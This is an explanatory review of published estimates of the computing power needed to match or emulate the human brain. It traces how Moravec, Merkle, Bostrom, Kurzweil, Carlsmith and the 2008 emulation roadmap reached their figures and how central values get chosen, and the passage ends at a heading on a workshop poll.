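# Compilations of brain compute estimates and how their central values were chosen

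## What brain compute estimates measure and why they differ

A brain compute estimate is an estimate of how much computing power a machine would need to match or emulate a human brain. Researchers have published such estimates since at least the 1950s, often to forecast when computer hardware would catch up with the brain. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has published a web catalogue, *Brain performance in FLOPS*, whose estimates range from 10^12 to 10^28 operations per second, a spread of sixteen orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Most later writers have taken their number from a compilation, which is a table, dataset or review that gathers estimates by several authors or methods. To interpret such a number, readers need to know what its original author counted, in what unit, and for what purpose.

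### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell that specialises in passing signals. When the voltage across its membrane reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down a long fibre (the axon) to junctions with other cells, called synapses. There the spike can release chemicals that push the next neuron's voltage up or down. Modellers summarise the expected size of this push in a single number, the synaptic weight, and much of learning seems to consist of changes in these weights. Most estimators assign a number of operations to each arrival of a spike at a synapse, called a "spike through synapse".

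In 2009, Azevedo and colleagues counted about 86 billion neurons in the adult male brain, with an uncertainty of about 8 billion. Synapses are harder to count because they are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay soon after death. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) found that most sources give an average of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron and a total between 10^14 and 10^15.

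The average firing rate is even less certain. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but recordings from living animals mostly show rates between 0.01 and 10, and even those may be too high because electrodes tend to find the active cells. In 2003, Peter Lennie calculated that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, has enough energy for about 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, or 0.94 if every assumption underestimates the energy a spike uses. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Carlsmith gives this metabolic evidence the most weight and adopts 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. The experts he interviewed tended to use 1 to 10, and many of the older estimates use rates near 100, so the choice of firing rate alone can make two estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

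### What the units count

The commonest unit is now FLOP/s, floating point operations per second. A floating point number is a string of significant digits with an exponent, as in scientific notation, and one operation is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers. Older and looser units fill the rest of the literature:

- "Operations" or "calculations" per second, where the author decides what counts as one.
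- MIPS, millions of instructions per second, a rating for processors. An instruction may be an addition, but it may also be a comparison or a fetch from memory.
- Bits per second, which measure a flow of information and say nothing directly about arithmetic.
- Synaptic operations per second, which count events at synapses, however much arithmetic it takes to imitate one.

There is no fixed rate for converting between these units. In 1996 Robert Freitas, a writer on nanotechnology, multiplied 10^10 neurons by 1,000 synapses and 10 firings a second to get 10^14 bits per second. He then divided by 64, because the largest supercomputers handled numbers in 64-bit words, and arrived at roughly 10^12 FLOP/s. Two years later the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumed 5 bits per signal, counted each bit as an operation, and arrived at about 10^17 operations per second. Counting each bit as an operation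 would put Freitas's estimate at 10^14, while dividing by 64 would put Bostrom's near 4 × 10^15. Nearly two of the five orders of magnitude between their published answers therefore come from how they converted bits into operations.

Neither convention is clearly wrong. A standard FLOP operates on 32-bit numbers, while one study estimated that a synapse's strength stores at least 4.7 bits, and other estimates are lower. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit operations would be enough. Counting each synaptic event as one FLOP therefore seems to assume more precision than necessary, and how much to adjust for the difference is a matter of judgement.

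FLOP/s also leaves out memory and how fast a machine moves data. When Eugene Izhikevich ran a simulation on the scale of the human brain, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synaptic weights, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith assumes ample memory and bandwidth, so his figures do not show which actual computers could perform the brain's tasks.

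### One estimate, worked through

The usual calculation is a single multiplication:

FLOP/s = synapses × average firing rate × operations per spike through synapse

With the low and high inputs that Carlsmith considers plausible, it goes as follows.

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOPs per spike through synapse | 1 | 100 |
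| **Product, in FLOP/s** | **10^13** | **10^17** |

The low value of one FLOP per spike assumes that a spike adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one addition. The high value of 100 allows for more complex biology. It more than covers, for example, the 40 FLOPs that the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar budgets for the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over some 20 milliseconds. FLOPs per spike accounts for half of the four orders of magnitude between the two products. Nobody can measure it directly, because it depends on which details a model can safely ignore.

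Other assumptions raise the estimate further. If the average rate is 10 spikes per second, the high product becomes 10^18. Some brain simulations update every synapse a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived. At that rate, even one FLOP per update requires 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s.

The formula also omits the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. A model may have to update a neuron's state far more often than the neuron fires, so this computation may not be negligible, even though there are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses. A simple integrate-and-fire model, which sums inputs until they cross a threshold, needs 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the membrane, needs about a million. For 10^11 neurons, the totals are roughly 10^15 and 10^17 FLOP/s, respectively. Learning requires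 additional compute, perhaps only a factor of two if the brain's method resembles those commonly used in machine learning.

Carlsmith estimates 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for synapses and the same for firing decisions. His range for learning has the same upper end but a lower floor. He says the ranges are similar because he started with one FLOP per spike, noticed that a cushion of 10 to 100 times would cover most of the complications, and did not analyse each part independently. The ranges are best read as ballpark figures that cover several models he finds plausible, not as confidence intervals.

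Carlsmith lists nine authors who used some version of this multiplication between 1989 and 2017. Their results range from about 10^12 to 10^17, in various units, and he traces most of the variation to their synapse counts and firing rates. If it is a mistake to assign a small, fixed amount of compute to each spike, all nine estimates share that mistake, so their agreement in a compilation is much weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent methods would be.

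### Four methods of estimation

The multiplication above is an example of the **mechanistic method**, in which the estimator counts the brain's parts and events and assigns operations to each. The method's weak point is the choice of parts. Nvidia's V100 chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. An investigator who did not understand the chip might count one FLOP per transistor per tick and estimate 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, when the chip performs about 10^14. The method can also underestimate compute if important computation happens inside parts that the estimator treats as simple.

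The **functional method** starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do and scales the computation required up to the whole brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec judged that 10^9 calculations per second would reproduce the work of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. The brain has about 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 to a million times as many synapses, so scaling his figure gives anywhere from 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second, depending on which count is used. The program may also do less than the tissue does, and Moravec's covered only the detection of edges and motion.

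The **limit method** calculates a ceiling from the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy that depends on temperature. At body temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Converting this into a ceiling on FLOP/s requires the further assumption that one FLOP can replace whatever the brain does with one erased bit. Several, but not all, of the physicists and computer scientists Carlsmith consulted considered this assumption safe.

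The **communication method** estimates the brain's compute from the amount of signalling between its parts. AI Impacts estimates that the brain performs 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of how fast a computer moves information across a network. Each spike through a synapse counts as one traversal. Across eight supercomputers, TEPS and FLOP/s rose roughly together, and applying their ratio to the brain gives about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. AI Impacts has not investigated whether brains share this ratio.

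### Emulating a brain and doing what it does

"The computing power of the brain" can refer to two different quantities. The first is the compute needed for whole brain emulation, which is software that reproduces the internal workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as it does. The second is the compute that is enough to perform the tasks a brain can perform, by whatever internal means. Carlsmith, who studies the second, gives as example tasks writing code to solve a problem within an hour of reading its description, and reviewing a paper for the journal *Nature* within a week.

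The compute needed to emulate a brain depends on the level of detail in the software's description of it. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) estimates the compute needed at a series of levels. According to Carlsmith, the estimates range from 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of neuron populations to 10^43 FLOP/s for a model of the random behaviour of single molecules. Nobody supposes that a machine must track molecules to review a paper, but a person who wants to preserve a particular mind has reason to fear leaving something out.

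Simulating a chip's parts can take far more compute than reproducing what the chip does. Hobbyists built a transistor-by-transistor simulation of the 6502, a 1970s microprocessor that originally ran at about a million cycles per second. On a computer running at about a billion cycles per second, the simulation ran at about a thousand, so each simulated cycle took roughly a million of the computer's cycles. A program that only had to play the same video games would not need to simulate the transistors.

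A successful emulation would perform the brain's tasks, so the compute it needs is enough for task performance. But we may learn very little about the compute needed for emulation from a program that performs the tasks with less. Even a sound estimate for task performance usually establishes only that some amount of compute is enough. Carlsmith compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge. If there are 100,000, that many are enough to cross that river, but a better engineer might use far fewer.

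Both questions are about the compute needed to run the finished software, which is separate from the compute needed to produce it. The image classifier ResNet-152 uses about 10^10 FLOPs per image, while training it took about 10^19 FLOPs.

### Ways to pick a central value

Suppose a compilation lists three estimates of 10^14, 10^15 and 10^22 FLOP/s. Their ordinary average is about 3 × 10^21, which is roughly the largest estimate divided by three, because the other two are too small to affect it noticeably. People who summarise such lists therefore usually work with the exponents.

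For estimates of 10^14, 10^15 and 10^22, the median is the middle entry, 10^15. The geometric mean averages the exponents, which gives 10^17, a hundred times higher. If the top estimate rises to 10^28, the median stays at 10^15 and the geometric mean rises to 10^19. If the compiler drops the top estimate as not credible, both fall to about 3 × 10^14 (with two entries left, the median taken on exponents is halfway between them). The median protects well against one extreme estimate but less well against many near-copies, which are the more likely problem when so many authors have used one formula.

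A compiler can also ask experts. Sandberg and Bostrom reported an informal poll, taken at a workshop on brain emulation, about how detailed an emulation would need to be. A poll can draw on knowledge that no formula contains, but the result depends on who came, and attendees of such a workshop are unlikely to be typical of neuroscientists.

Finally, one can choose a threshold and judge how likely it is to be enough, as Carlsmith does when he calls 10^15 FLOP/s more likely than not to suffice for task performance. The threshold then depends on how much confidence one wants. If each of the three estimates above had an equal chance of being the true requirement, 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough with a probability of two thirds, but being 90 percent sure would require 10^22 FLOP/s.

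All of these procedures make sense only if the entries estimate the same quantity. If the 10^22 in the example is the compute needed for a detailed emulation and the two smaller figures are the compute needed for task performance, the geometric mean of 10^17 doesn't estimate either one.

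## Short comparisons before 2008 by Merkle, Bostrom and Kurzweil

Before anyone published a long catalogue of brain compute estimates, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle (1989), Nick Bostrom (1998 and 2003) and the inventor Ray Kurzweil (in a 2005 book) each compared two or three estimates in about a page. Their main ranges lie between 10^13 and 10^17 operations per second. Each author took a low estimate from the retina and a higher one from a count of synapses. The retina estimates all come from Hans Moravec or closely resemble his.

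### Moravec's retina estimate

The retina sends its output to the brain through the optic nerve, a cable of about a million fibres. Each fibre carries signals about one small patch of the image, indicating differences in light across space or time, so its signal amounts to the detection of an edge or a movement. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, reckoned that the retina processes about ten of these million-point images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for a comparable detection, which gave him the compute needed to match the retina:

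10^6 fibres × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second

He then estimated that the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so the whole brain would need 10^14 instructions per second.

The factor of 100,000 seems to include some rounding up. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A full square centimetre of that thickness would make the brain 30,000 times as large. Elsewhere he described the circuitry that detects edges and motion as a patch two centimetres wide and a tenth of a millimetre thick, which gives a ratio of nearly 50,000 if the patch is round. These ratios give 3 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^13 instructions per second for the brain.

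The result equals 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. Moravec thought this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. He meant the figure for very efficient programs that imitate what assemblies of about a thousand neurons do together. It therefore estimates the compute needed to perform the brain's tasks, assuming that somebody knows how to write such programs.

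Moravec also noticed that 10^14 synapses storing one byte each would hold 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte for each of the 100 million MIPS he estimated for the brain. He took this as support for his estimate, because computers have tended to have about the same ratio of memory to speed. The support is weak, because that ratio reflects what computer buyers find convenient and there is no strong reason for a brain to share it.

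Moravec had published lower figures before. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that in the early 1970s he compared switching operations in brains and computers and got about 10^12 operations per second for the brain. In the mid-1980s he estimated 10^9 for the retina, scaled it up by the number of neurons, and got 10^13, which he still used in his 1991 essay *The Universal Robot*. For his next book he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14. His retina estimate had not changed, so the tenfold increase came entirely from the change in scaling. With the neuron counts he gave in 1998, 10^8 in the retina and 10^11 in the brain, the older method would have produced 10^12.

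### The dispute over neurons and volume

Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, complained that Moravec had not tried to anticipate objections. In the same exchange Anders Sandberg, later a co-author of the 2008 roadmap on brain emulation, raised several. He argued that the retina may not be typical of nervous tissue, because it is highly optimised and has a fairly uniform structure. It also has to be flat to work, whereas the cortex appears to be a dense three-dimensional network, which could have much more computing power. Sandberg thought these differences ruled out a comparison by volume and preferred to count neurons, which made the brain only 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as the retina.

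He concluded that Moravec's 10^8 MIPS might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. This must be a slip, since a smaller brain-to-retina ratio gives a lower estimate for the brain. Scaling up the retina's 1,000 MIPS using Sandberg's neuron counts gives between 10^6 and 10^7 MIPS, which would make Moravec's figure 10 to 100 times too large.

Sandberg also made a rough estimate. He divided the 30 billion cells of the cortex into columns of about 100 neurons and rounded the number of columns down to 10^8. If each column connects to 1 percent of the others, there are 10^14 links, and 100 spikes a second on each link make 10^16 events a second. At one instruction per event, this gives 10^16 instructions per second for the cortex, a hundred times Moravec's figure. The number of links grows with the square of the number of columns, so using the 3 × 10^8 columns implied by his cell count would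 raise the estimate ninefold, to nearly 10^17.

Moravec defended the use of volume on evolutionary grounds. Two small neurons use about as much material and energy as one neuron twice the size, so he expected natural selection to maximise computation per unit of volume, whatever the number of cells. A single neuron with 10,000 synapses might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 synapses each. He accepted that the retina was untypical and said he would use another structure if he had convincing computer programs to compare it with. His estimate for the brain would be too high if the need to be thin and transparent had made the retina unusually dense in computation, but too low if tissue without that constraint had evolved better designs. He gave little weight to spike counts, because the same amount of switching can yield very different amounts of useful computation.

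Moravec seems to have the stronger argument if most of the computation happens at synapses, because his volume ratio is much closer to the ratio of synapses than a neuron count is. The larger assumption is that different kinds of brain tissue do similar amounts of work for their size. Moravec similarly wrote in a 2000 essay that all the brain's neurons seem to do about as much work as those in the visual system. Carlsmith gives retina-based estimates less weight partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain, and he notes that some newer neural network models of retinal cells imply higher estimates.

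### Merkle's three estimates

Merkle's *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989) compared a synapse count, a retina estimate and an energy calculation. For the synapse count, he multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 impulses per second to get 10^16 synapse operations per second. With Carlsmith's average rates of 0.1 to 1 impulses per second, the same count would give 10^14 to 10^15.

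Merkle's retina estimate resembles Moravec's, but it assumes about 100 additions for each fibre of the optic nerve, repeated 100 times a second rather than Moravec's 10. This gives 10^10 additions per second for the retina, which Merkle scaled up by the number of neurons. The textbook he used put the brain's total between 10^10 and 10^12, or 100 to 10,000 times the retina's, so his estimate for the brain was 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second. The range comes entirely from the uncertain neuron count. With the modern figure of 86 billion neurons, his method gives about 10^13.

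The energy calculation asks how many nerve impulses the brain can afford. It goes as follows:

1. The brain consumes about 25 watts. Merkle rounds this down to 10, because a significant fraction of the energy does no useful computing.
2. In an axon with an insulating sheath, an impulse jumps between gaps in the sheath, called nodes of Ranvier, which are about a millimetre apart. The membrane holds charge as a capacitor does. Each passing impulse discharges it, and the cell has to recharge it.
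3. A small node has a capacitance of about 3 × 10^-13 farads. The insulated stretch next to it is 500 times longer but has 250 times less capacitance per unit of area, so it adds twice as much again. The total is 9 × 10^-13 farads.
4. The effective voltage is about 0.11 volts, of which 0.06 comes from the resting voltage of the cell and 0.05 from the difference in sodium concentration across the membrane. The energy in a capacitor is half the capacitance times the voltage squared, which here is about 5 × 10^-15 joules.
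5. Ten watts divided by 5 × 10^-15 joules allows at most 2 × 10^15 one-millimetre jumps per second.

This upper limit is more than a million times lower than the one from Landauer's principle, because Merkle used the energy that a real nerve impulse uses. Thicker fibres and fibres without insulation use more energy, so the true number of jumps should be smaller. He thought the figure was unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

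To compare jumps with synapse operations, Merkle needed the average distance between synapses. Textbooks did not usually give it, so he estimated it from the fact that a person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds. A synapse takes about a millisecond to pass on a signal, so the signal can cross at most 100 synapses in that time, and it probably travels about 100 millimetres. That makes one synapse per millimetre, so he counted one jump as one synapse operation.

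This looks like the weakest step. It follows a single path through the brain, but an axon branches and delivers each spike to a thousand or more synapses. The number of synapses a signal crosses in sequence is therefore a poor guide to how many lie along each millimetre of branching axon. If each millimetre has many more than one, the energy budget allows many more synapse operations than Merkle calculated, although the branches also use energy that he did not count.

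Merkle concluded that the brain's raw power was between 10^13 and 10^16 operations per second, and did not pick any of the three estimates as his best. The top of the range comes from the synapse count, which is five times his energy ceiling but within the factor of ten he allowed for error. The bottom is the middle of the retina range, and he did not explain why he left out the lowest part, from 10^12 to 10^13. The range also mixes units, since he considered an addition in the retina more powerful than an event at a synapse, and thought this might be why the brain performs fewer additions. Sandberg's later summary in *Energetics of the brain and AI* gives the range directly after the energy calculation, so readers can easily miss that the lower end comes from the retina.

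### Bostrom's lower and upper figures

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) compared two estimates. The higher one assumed 10^11 neurons with 5 × 10^3 synapses each, signals at 100 a second, and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he gave as 10^17 operations per second. He thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower. The lower estimate was Moravec's 10^14.

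Bostrom attributed the gap of three orders of magnitude to redundancy. Large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise, so a program might replace the whole pool with something that needs much less computation. He saw no reason to think the retina was more redundant than the cortex, and if anything he expected the opposite, because the retina's task of detecting edges is a low-level one that evolution has probably optimised well.

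But most of the gap could equally come from the firing rate, since recordings and the brain's energy budget both point to an average far below 100 Hz. The table changes only Bostrom's firing rate, except in the last column, which also counts each signal as one operation instead of five.

| Average signals per second | Five operations per signal | One operation per signal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Bostrom) | 2.5 × 10^17 | 5 × 10^16 |
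| 10 | 2.5 × 10^16 | 5 × 10^15 |
| 1 | 2.5 × 10^15 | 5 × 10^14 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 × 10^14 | 5 × 10^13 |

At 0.1 signals a second, the estimate from the synapse count is within a factor of three of Moravec's figure, with no allowance for redundancy. Bostrom acknowledged in a note that his inputs seemed too high rather than too low. The figure of 100 signals a second can still be defended, because in the same note he treated it as a time resolution of 10 milliseconds, and a program that updates every synapse at fixed intervals does the same work however rarely the neurons fire. He thought a resolution of about one millisecond would be enough for nearly all purposes. That would multiply the estimate by ten, but he left the estimate unchanged because the other inputs were generous.

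He concluded that human-level intelligence probably requires between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second, depending on how well programmers can optimise the software. The upper figure is for simulating every neuron individually, and the lower one is for replacing whole groups of a thousand neurons with more efficient software. He added that if people can only learn to build these replacements by first building a whole artificial brain, the lower figure will apply only to machines that come after the first one to match a human.

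In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom mentioned an estimate from early auditory processing that also came to 10^14. He then added a much higher figure from Blue Brain, a project to simulate a column of 10,000 neurons in detail on a computer capable of 2.28 × 10^13 FLOP/s. He scaled this up to about 2 × 10^19 for the whole brain, which matches a million such columns, or 10^10 neurons. Using the 10^11 neurons from his own calculation would give 2 × 10^20. He said the project might provide hard evidence for an upper bound, but he did not revise the range in his conclusion.

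In *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), Bostrom used the same two methods and got about 10^14 from the retina and 10^16 to 10^17 from synapses. He wanted to know how much computation it would take to emulate a human mind with its conscious experience. He assumed only that copying the brain's computational processes in fine enough detail, such as synapse by synapse, would be sufficient to produce that experience. This assumption does not cover a program that replaces a thousand neurons with a shortcut, so Moravec's retina figure fits this question less well than it fits the 1998 question. Bostrom noted that simulating the insides of synapses and dendrites (the branches on which a neuron receives signals) could take more than 10^17.

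Bostrom estimated that simulating the entire mental history of humankind would take 10^33 to 10^36 operations. Like the band of 10^14 to 10^17, this range spans three orders of magnitude. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10^42 operations per second, so an error of several orders of magnitude would make little difference to his argument. Other uses of the band may tolerate less error. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 table listed the estimates of Merkle, Moravec and Bostrom as separate entries.

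### Kurzweil's choice of 10^16

Kurzweil relied mainly on functional estimates and gave three in 2005, all in calculations per second. The first is Moravec's, using weight instead of volume. The second comes from the auditory researcher Lloyd Watts, whose software locates a sound partly by the difference between when it reaches each ear. The third comes from a University of Texas simulation of a small part of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain.

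| Tissue | Compute for the part | How Kurzweil scaled it | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-processing layer of the retina | 10^9 | Weight, × 75,000 | About 10^14 |
| Regions that locate sounds | 10^11 | Share of neurons, × 1,000 | About 10^14 |
| 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum | 10^8 | Number of neurons, × 10^7 | About 10^15 |

Kurzweil took the similarity of the three answers as evidence that his approach was sound. It is some evidence, since the programs imitate different tissues, but he scaled the retina estimate by weight and the other two by number of neurons. If he had used neurons for all three, the retina estimate would have been about 10^12, and the answers would have spanned three orders of magnitude instead of one.

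The other two estimates also have problems. Kurzweil said the regions that locate sounds contain at least 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons. If they contain more than that, the multiplier is smaller and the result falls below 10^14. The cerebellum has more than half of the brain's neurons and repeats one basic wiring pattern billions of times, so the computation needed to simulate one of its neurons may be a poor guide to the amount needed for a neuron in the cortex.

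Kurzweil's functional estimates ranged from 10^14 to 10^15, but he adopted 10^16. He wanted a more conservative figure, by which he meant a higher one, because the effort to understand how the brain functions was at an early stage. The adopted figure is ten times his highest estimate and a hundred times the other two, and he did not derive the size of this safety margin from anything. He thought that even an error of a factor of a thousand would do little harm to his wider argument, so he did not need a precise margin. He then described 10^14 to 10^16 as likely to be sufficient for functional equivalence, making the figure with the safety margin the upper end of his range.

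The number 10^16 also appears in Kurzweil's separate estimate for copying a particular person's personality, which he thought might require simulating individual neurons and their parts. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections each and assumed that a connection resets in five milliseconds, which allows 200 events a second. He rounded the product, 2 × 10^16, to 10^16 synaptic transactions per second. Models of single neurons suggested about 1,000 calculations per transaction, which brought the total to 10^19 calculations per second.

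Kurzweil's synapse count is a count of transactions, and he assigned a thousand calculations to each one. It therefore doesn't confirm the 10^16 he adopted, though a reader who sees both passages could easily think it does. In a later chapter he wrote that functional simulation needs about a thousand times less compute than simulating the parts of neurons, and illustrated this by comparing 10^16 with 10^19. If he had used his actual estimate of 10^14 to 10^15, the factor would have been 10,000 to 100,000.

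Kurzweil called 10^19 an upper bound, which makes it reasonable to assume that every connection works as fast as it can. The figure is much too high as an estimate of the typical load. If neurons fire once a second on average and the program computes only when a spike arrives, his other inputs give 10^17, even with a thousand calculations for every spike.

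## Emulation requirements by level of detail in the 2008 roadmap and its 2025 successor

Kurzweil thought copying a personality might take a thousand times more compute than reproducing the brain's functions. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how the requirement grows as a brain model includes more biological detail. They defined eleven levels of detail and gave compute figures for eight of them, ranging from 10^15 to 10^43 FLOP/s. A reader who wants a single number from the roadmap has to pick a level, and the main guidance for doing so is an assumption about how brains work and an informal poll.

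### The eleven levels

The neuroscientist John Fiala proposed the original scheme at a Future of Humanity Institute workshop in Oxford in May 2007, and Sandberg and Bostrom adapted it. From level 4 to level 10, each level's model includes everything in the previous one and adds finer detail.

| Level | What the model represents | FLOP/s, as printed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | Information and its processing, as in classic AI | No figure |
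| 2. Brain region connectivity | Brain areas as modules, and the links between them | No figure |
| 3. Analog network population | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Individual spikes and changing synapses | 10^18 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages within each neuron | 10^22 |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10^25 |
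| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and gene expression | 10^26 |
| 8. States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together | 10^27 |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where the complexes are inside the cell | 10^30 |
| 10. Single molecules | The position and random behaviour of every molecule | 10^43 |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | No figure |

Coarser models need less compute but more understanding of the brain. Physicists know the basic mechanics of molecules well, so a model at level 10 mostly needs an enormous amount of simple data and an extremely powerful computer. A model at level 2 would require knowing what each brain region computes. Sandberg and Bostrom put question marks instead of figures at levels 1 and 2.

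### Checking the arithmetic

Each figure is the product of three inputs:

FLOP/s = entities × FLOPs per entity at each time step × time steps per second

| Level | Entities | FLOPs per entity | Steps per second | Product | Printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10^13 connections | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 | 10^15 |
| 4 | 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^3 | 10^19 | 10^18 |
| 5 | 10^15 compartments | 10^3 "per ms" | 10^4 | 10^21 or 10^22 | 10^22 |
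| 6 | 10^18 concentrations | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 10 | 10^25 molecules | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 | 10^43 |

**Level 3** divides the brain into 10^8 populations of about 1,000 neurons each. With 10^13 connections between them and one operation per connection a hundred times a second, this requires 10^15 FLOP/s. The populations are about the size of the assemblies that Moravec hoped to replace with efficient programs, and the estimate is only ten times his.

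**Level 4** has 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses, with ten operations per synapse every millisecond. That makes 10^19 FLOP/s, ten times the printed figure. Sandberg and Bostrom may have had 10^14 synapses in mind, or a single operation per update, either of which would give 10^18 FLOP/s. Simple integrate-and-fire models of the 10^11 neurons add only about 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

The assumption that the program must update every synapse every millisecond matters more than the slip. If neurons fire once a second and the program computes only when a spike arrives, the same ten operations per synapse come to 10^16 FLOP/s, a thousand times less than 10^19. The roadmap's chapter on neural simulation gives a formula that leads to a similar figure, for programs that update each neuron at every step but update synapses only when spikes arrive. With one spike a second, 10,000 synapses per neuron and steps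 of 0.1 milliseconds, 10^11 neurons need 10^15 neuron updates and 10^15 synaptic events per second. At ten operations each, this is 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The reduction is possible only if the program can ignore a synapse between spikes, or can calculate how it changed since the last spike when the next one arrives.

**Level 5** divides each neuron into compartments, stretches of membrane short enough that the voltage is nearly the same throughout. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 10^4 compartments per neuron, about one per synapse. They shortened the time step to 0.1 milliseconds, which is about how long an ion channel takes to open.

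The roadmap states the computing requirement ambiguously, as 10^3 FLOPS "per ms per compartment". Read literally, this means 10^6 operations per second for each compartment and 10^21 for the brain, however many time steps the program takes. The printed 10^22 requires a thousand operations at every step of 0.1 milliseconds. The literal reading seems more likely to be right, because the roadmap reproduces Izhikevich's count of 1,200 FLOPs per millisecond for the Hodgkin–Huxley model, and its own figure looks like a rounded version of that.

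Level 6 counts operations differently from level 5. At level 5, each compartment has ten state variables (quantities such as voltage that the program has to keep up to date), and a thousand operations cover all ten. At level 6, there are 10^16 compartments with 100 metabolites in each, and each of the 10^18 concentrations takes a thousand operations per step. If level 6 used as many operations per variable as the printed figure for level 5, its total would be 10^24 instead of 10^25. The difference in counting therefore accounts for one of the three orders of magnitude between the two levels. Levels 7 to 9 follow the level 6 rule, so their totals include the same factor of ten.

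**Level 10** tracks 10^25 molecules in time steps of 10^-15 seconds. It needs 10^13 times as much compute as level 9, and the shorter time step accounts for nine of those thirteen orders of magnitude.

A simulation that the roadmap describes allows a rough check on the middle of the table. In 2006, Djurfeldt and colleagues simulated 22 million neurons, with six compartments each and 11 billion synapses in total, on a supercomputer with a nominal capacity of 1.15 × 10^13 FLOP/s. One second of brain activity took 5,942 seconds to compute. Scaling this up to 10^15 synapses gives about 6 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is between the two readings of level 5, although six compartments per neuron is far fewer than 10^4.

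In 2007 Frye and colleagues simulated 8 million simpler spiking neurons, with 6,300 synapses each, at a tenth of real-time speed on 4,096 processors. If those processors had half the capacity of the 8,000-processor machine that Blue Brain used, the same scaling gives about 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, between the printed and corrected figures for level 4. Both results include capacity that sat idle while processors waited for data, so the number of operations actually performed must have been lower.

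Sandberg and Bostrom also estimated when supercomputers would reach each level: 2019 for level 4, 2033 for level 5 and 2044 for level 6. Since each factor of ten adds roughly three and a half years, correcting level 4 to 10^19 would move its date to 2022 or 2023. The dates make more sense as forecasts for the world's largest machines than for the $1 million budget given in the column heading. The first entry refers to Roadrunner, the fastest computer of 2008, and elsewhere the roadmap puts the price of that year's top system at about $100 million.

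### Scale separation

The choice of level depends on an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. It holds if, at some level, the larger and slower processes are insensitive to the details of the smaller and faster ones. A computer chip meets this condition. Its currents fluctuate, but its logic operations depend only on whether each signal counts as a 0 or a 1, so a program can emulate the chip by tracking bits. The assumption fails for turbulent fluids, where small eddies affect large ones, so predicting the large-scale flow requires simulating the small scale as well.

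The brain might have a cut-off of this kind at the synapse, where a simple rule for signals and synaptic strengths could replace the chemistry. It might also have one between the level of single molecules and the level of their concentrations. Sandberg and Bostrom thought a cut-off at the level of minicolumns (small groups of cortical neurons) was perhaps less likely. If no cut-off exists at any workable level, whole brain emulation is infeasible, though simulations of particular phenomena would still be useful.

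In experiments, stimulating a single neuron has influenced animals' decisions about what they sense, which suggests that a very small disturbance can sometimes change behaviour. This is evidence against models that keep only the averages of large populations, but weaker evidence against level 4, which represents every neuron.

Some error may also be tolerable, because the brain is noisy and a person remains the same person despite the noise. An emulation whose errors are smaller than this natural variation would be practically indistinguishable from one of the ways the original brain might have developed. Nobody has shown which level of detail meets that standard. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested finding out by simulating the same tissue at several levels and checking where the results begin to differ.

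If scale separation holds, the compute requirement for emulation is the figure for the coarsest level of detail that works. Each of the eight figures is for a different level, so their average would have no useful meaning.

### The workshop poll

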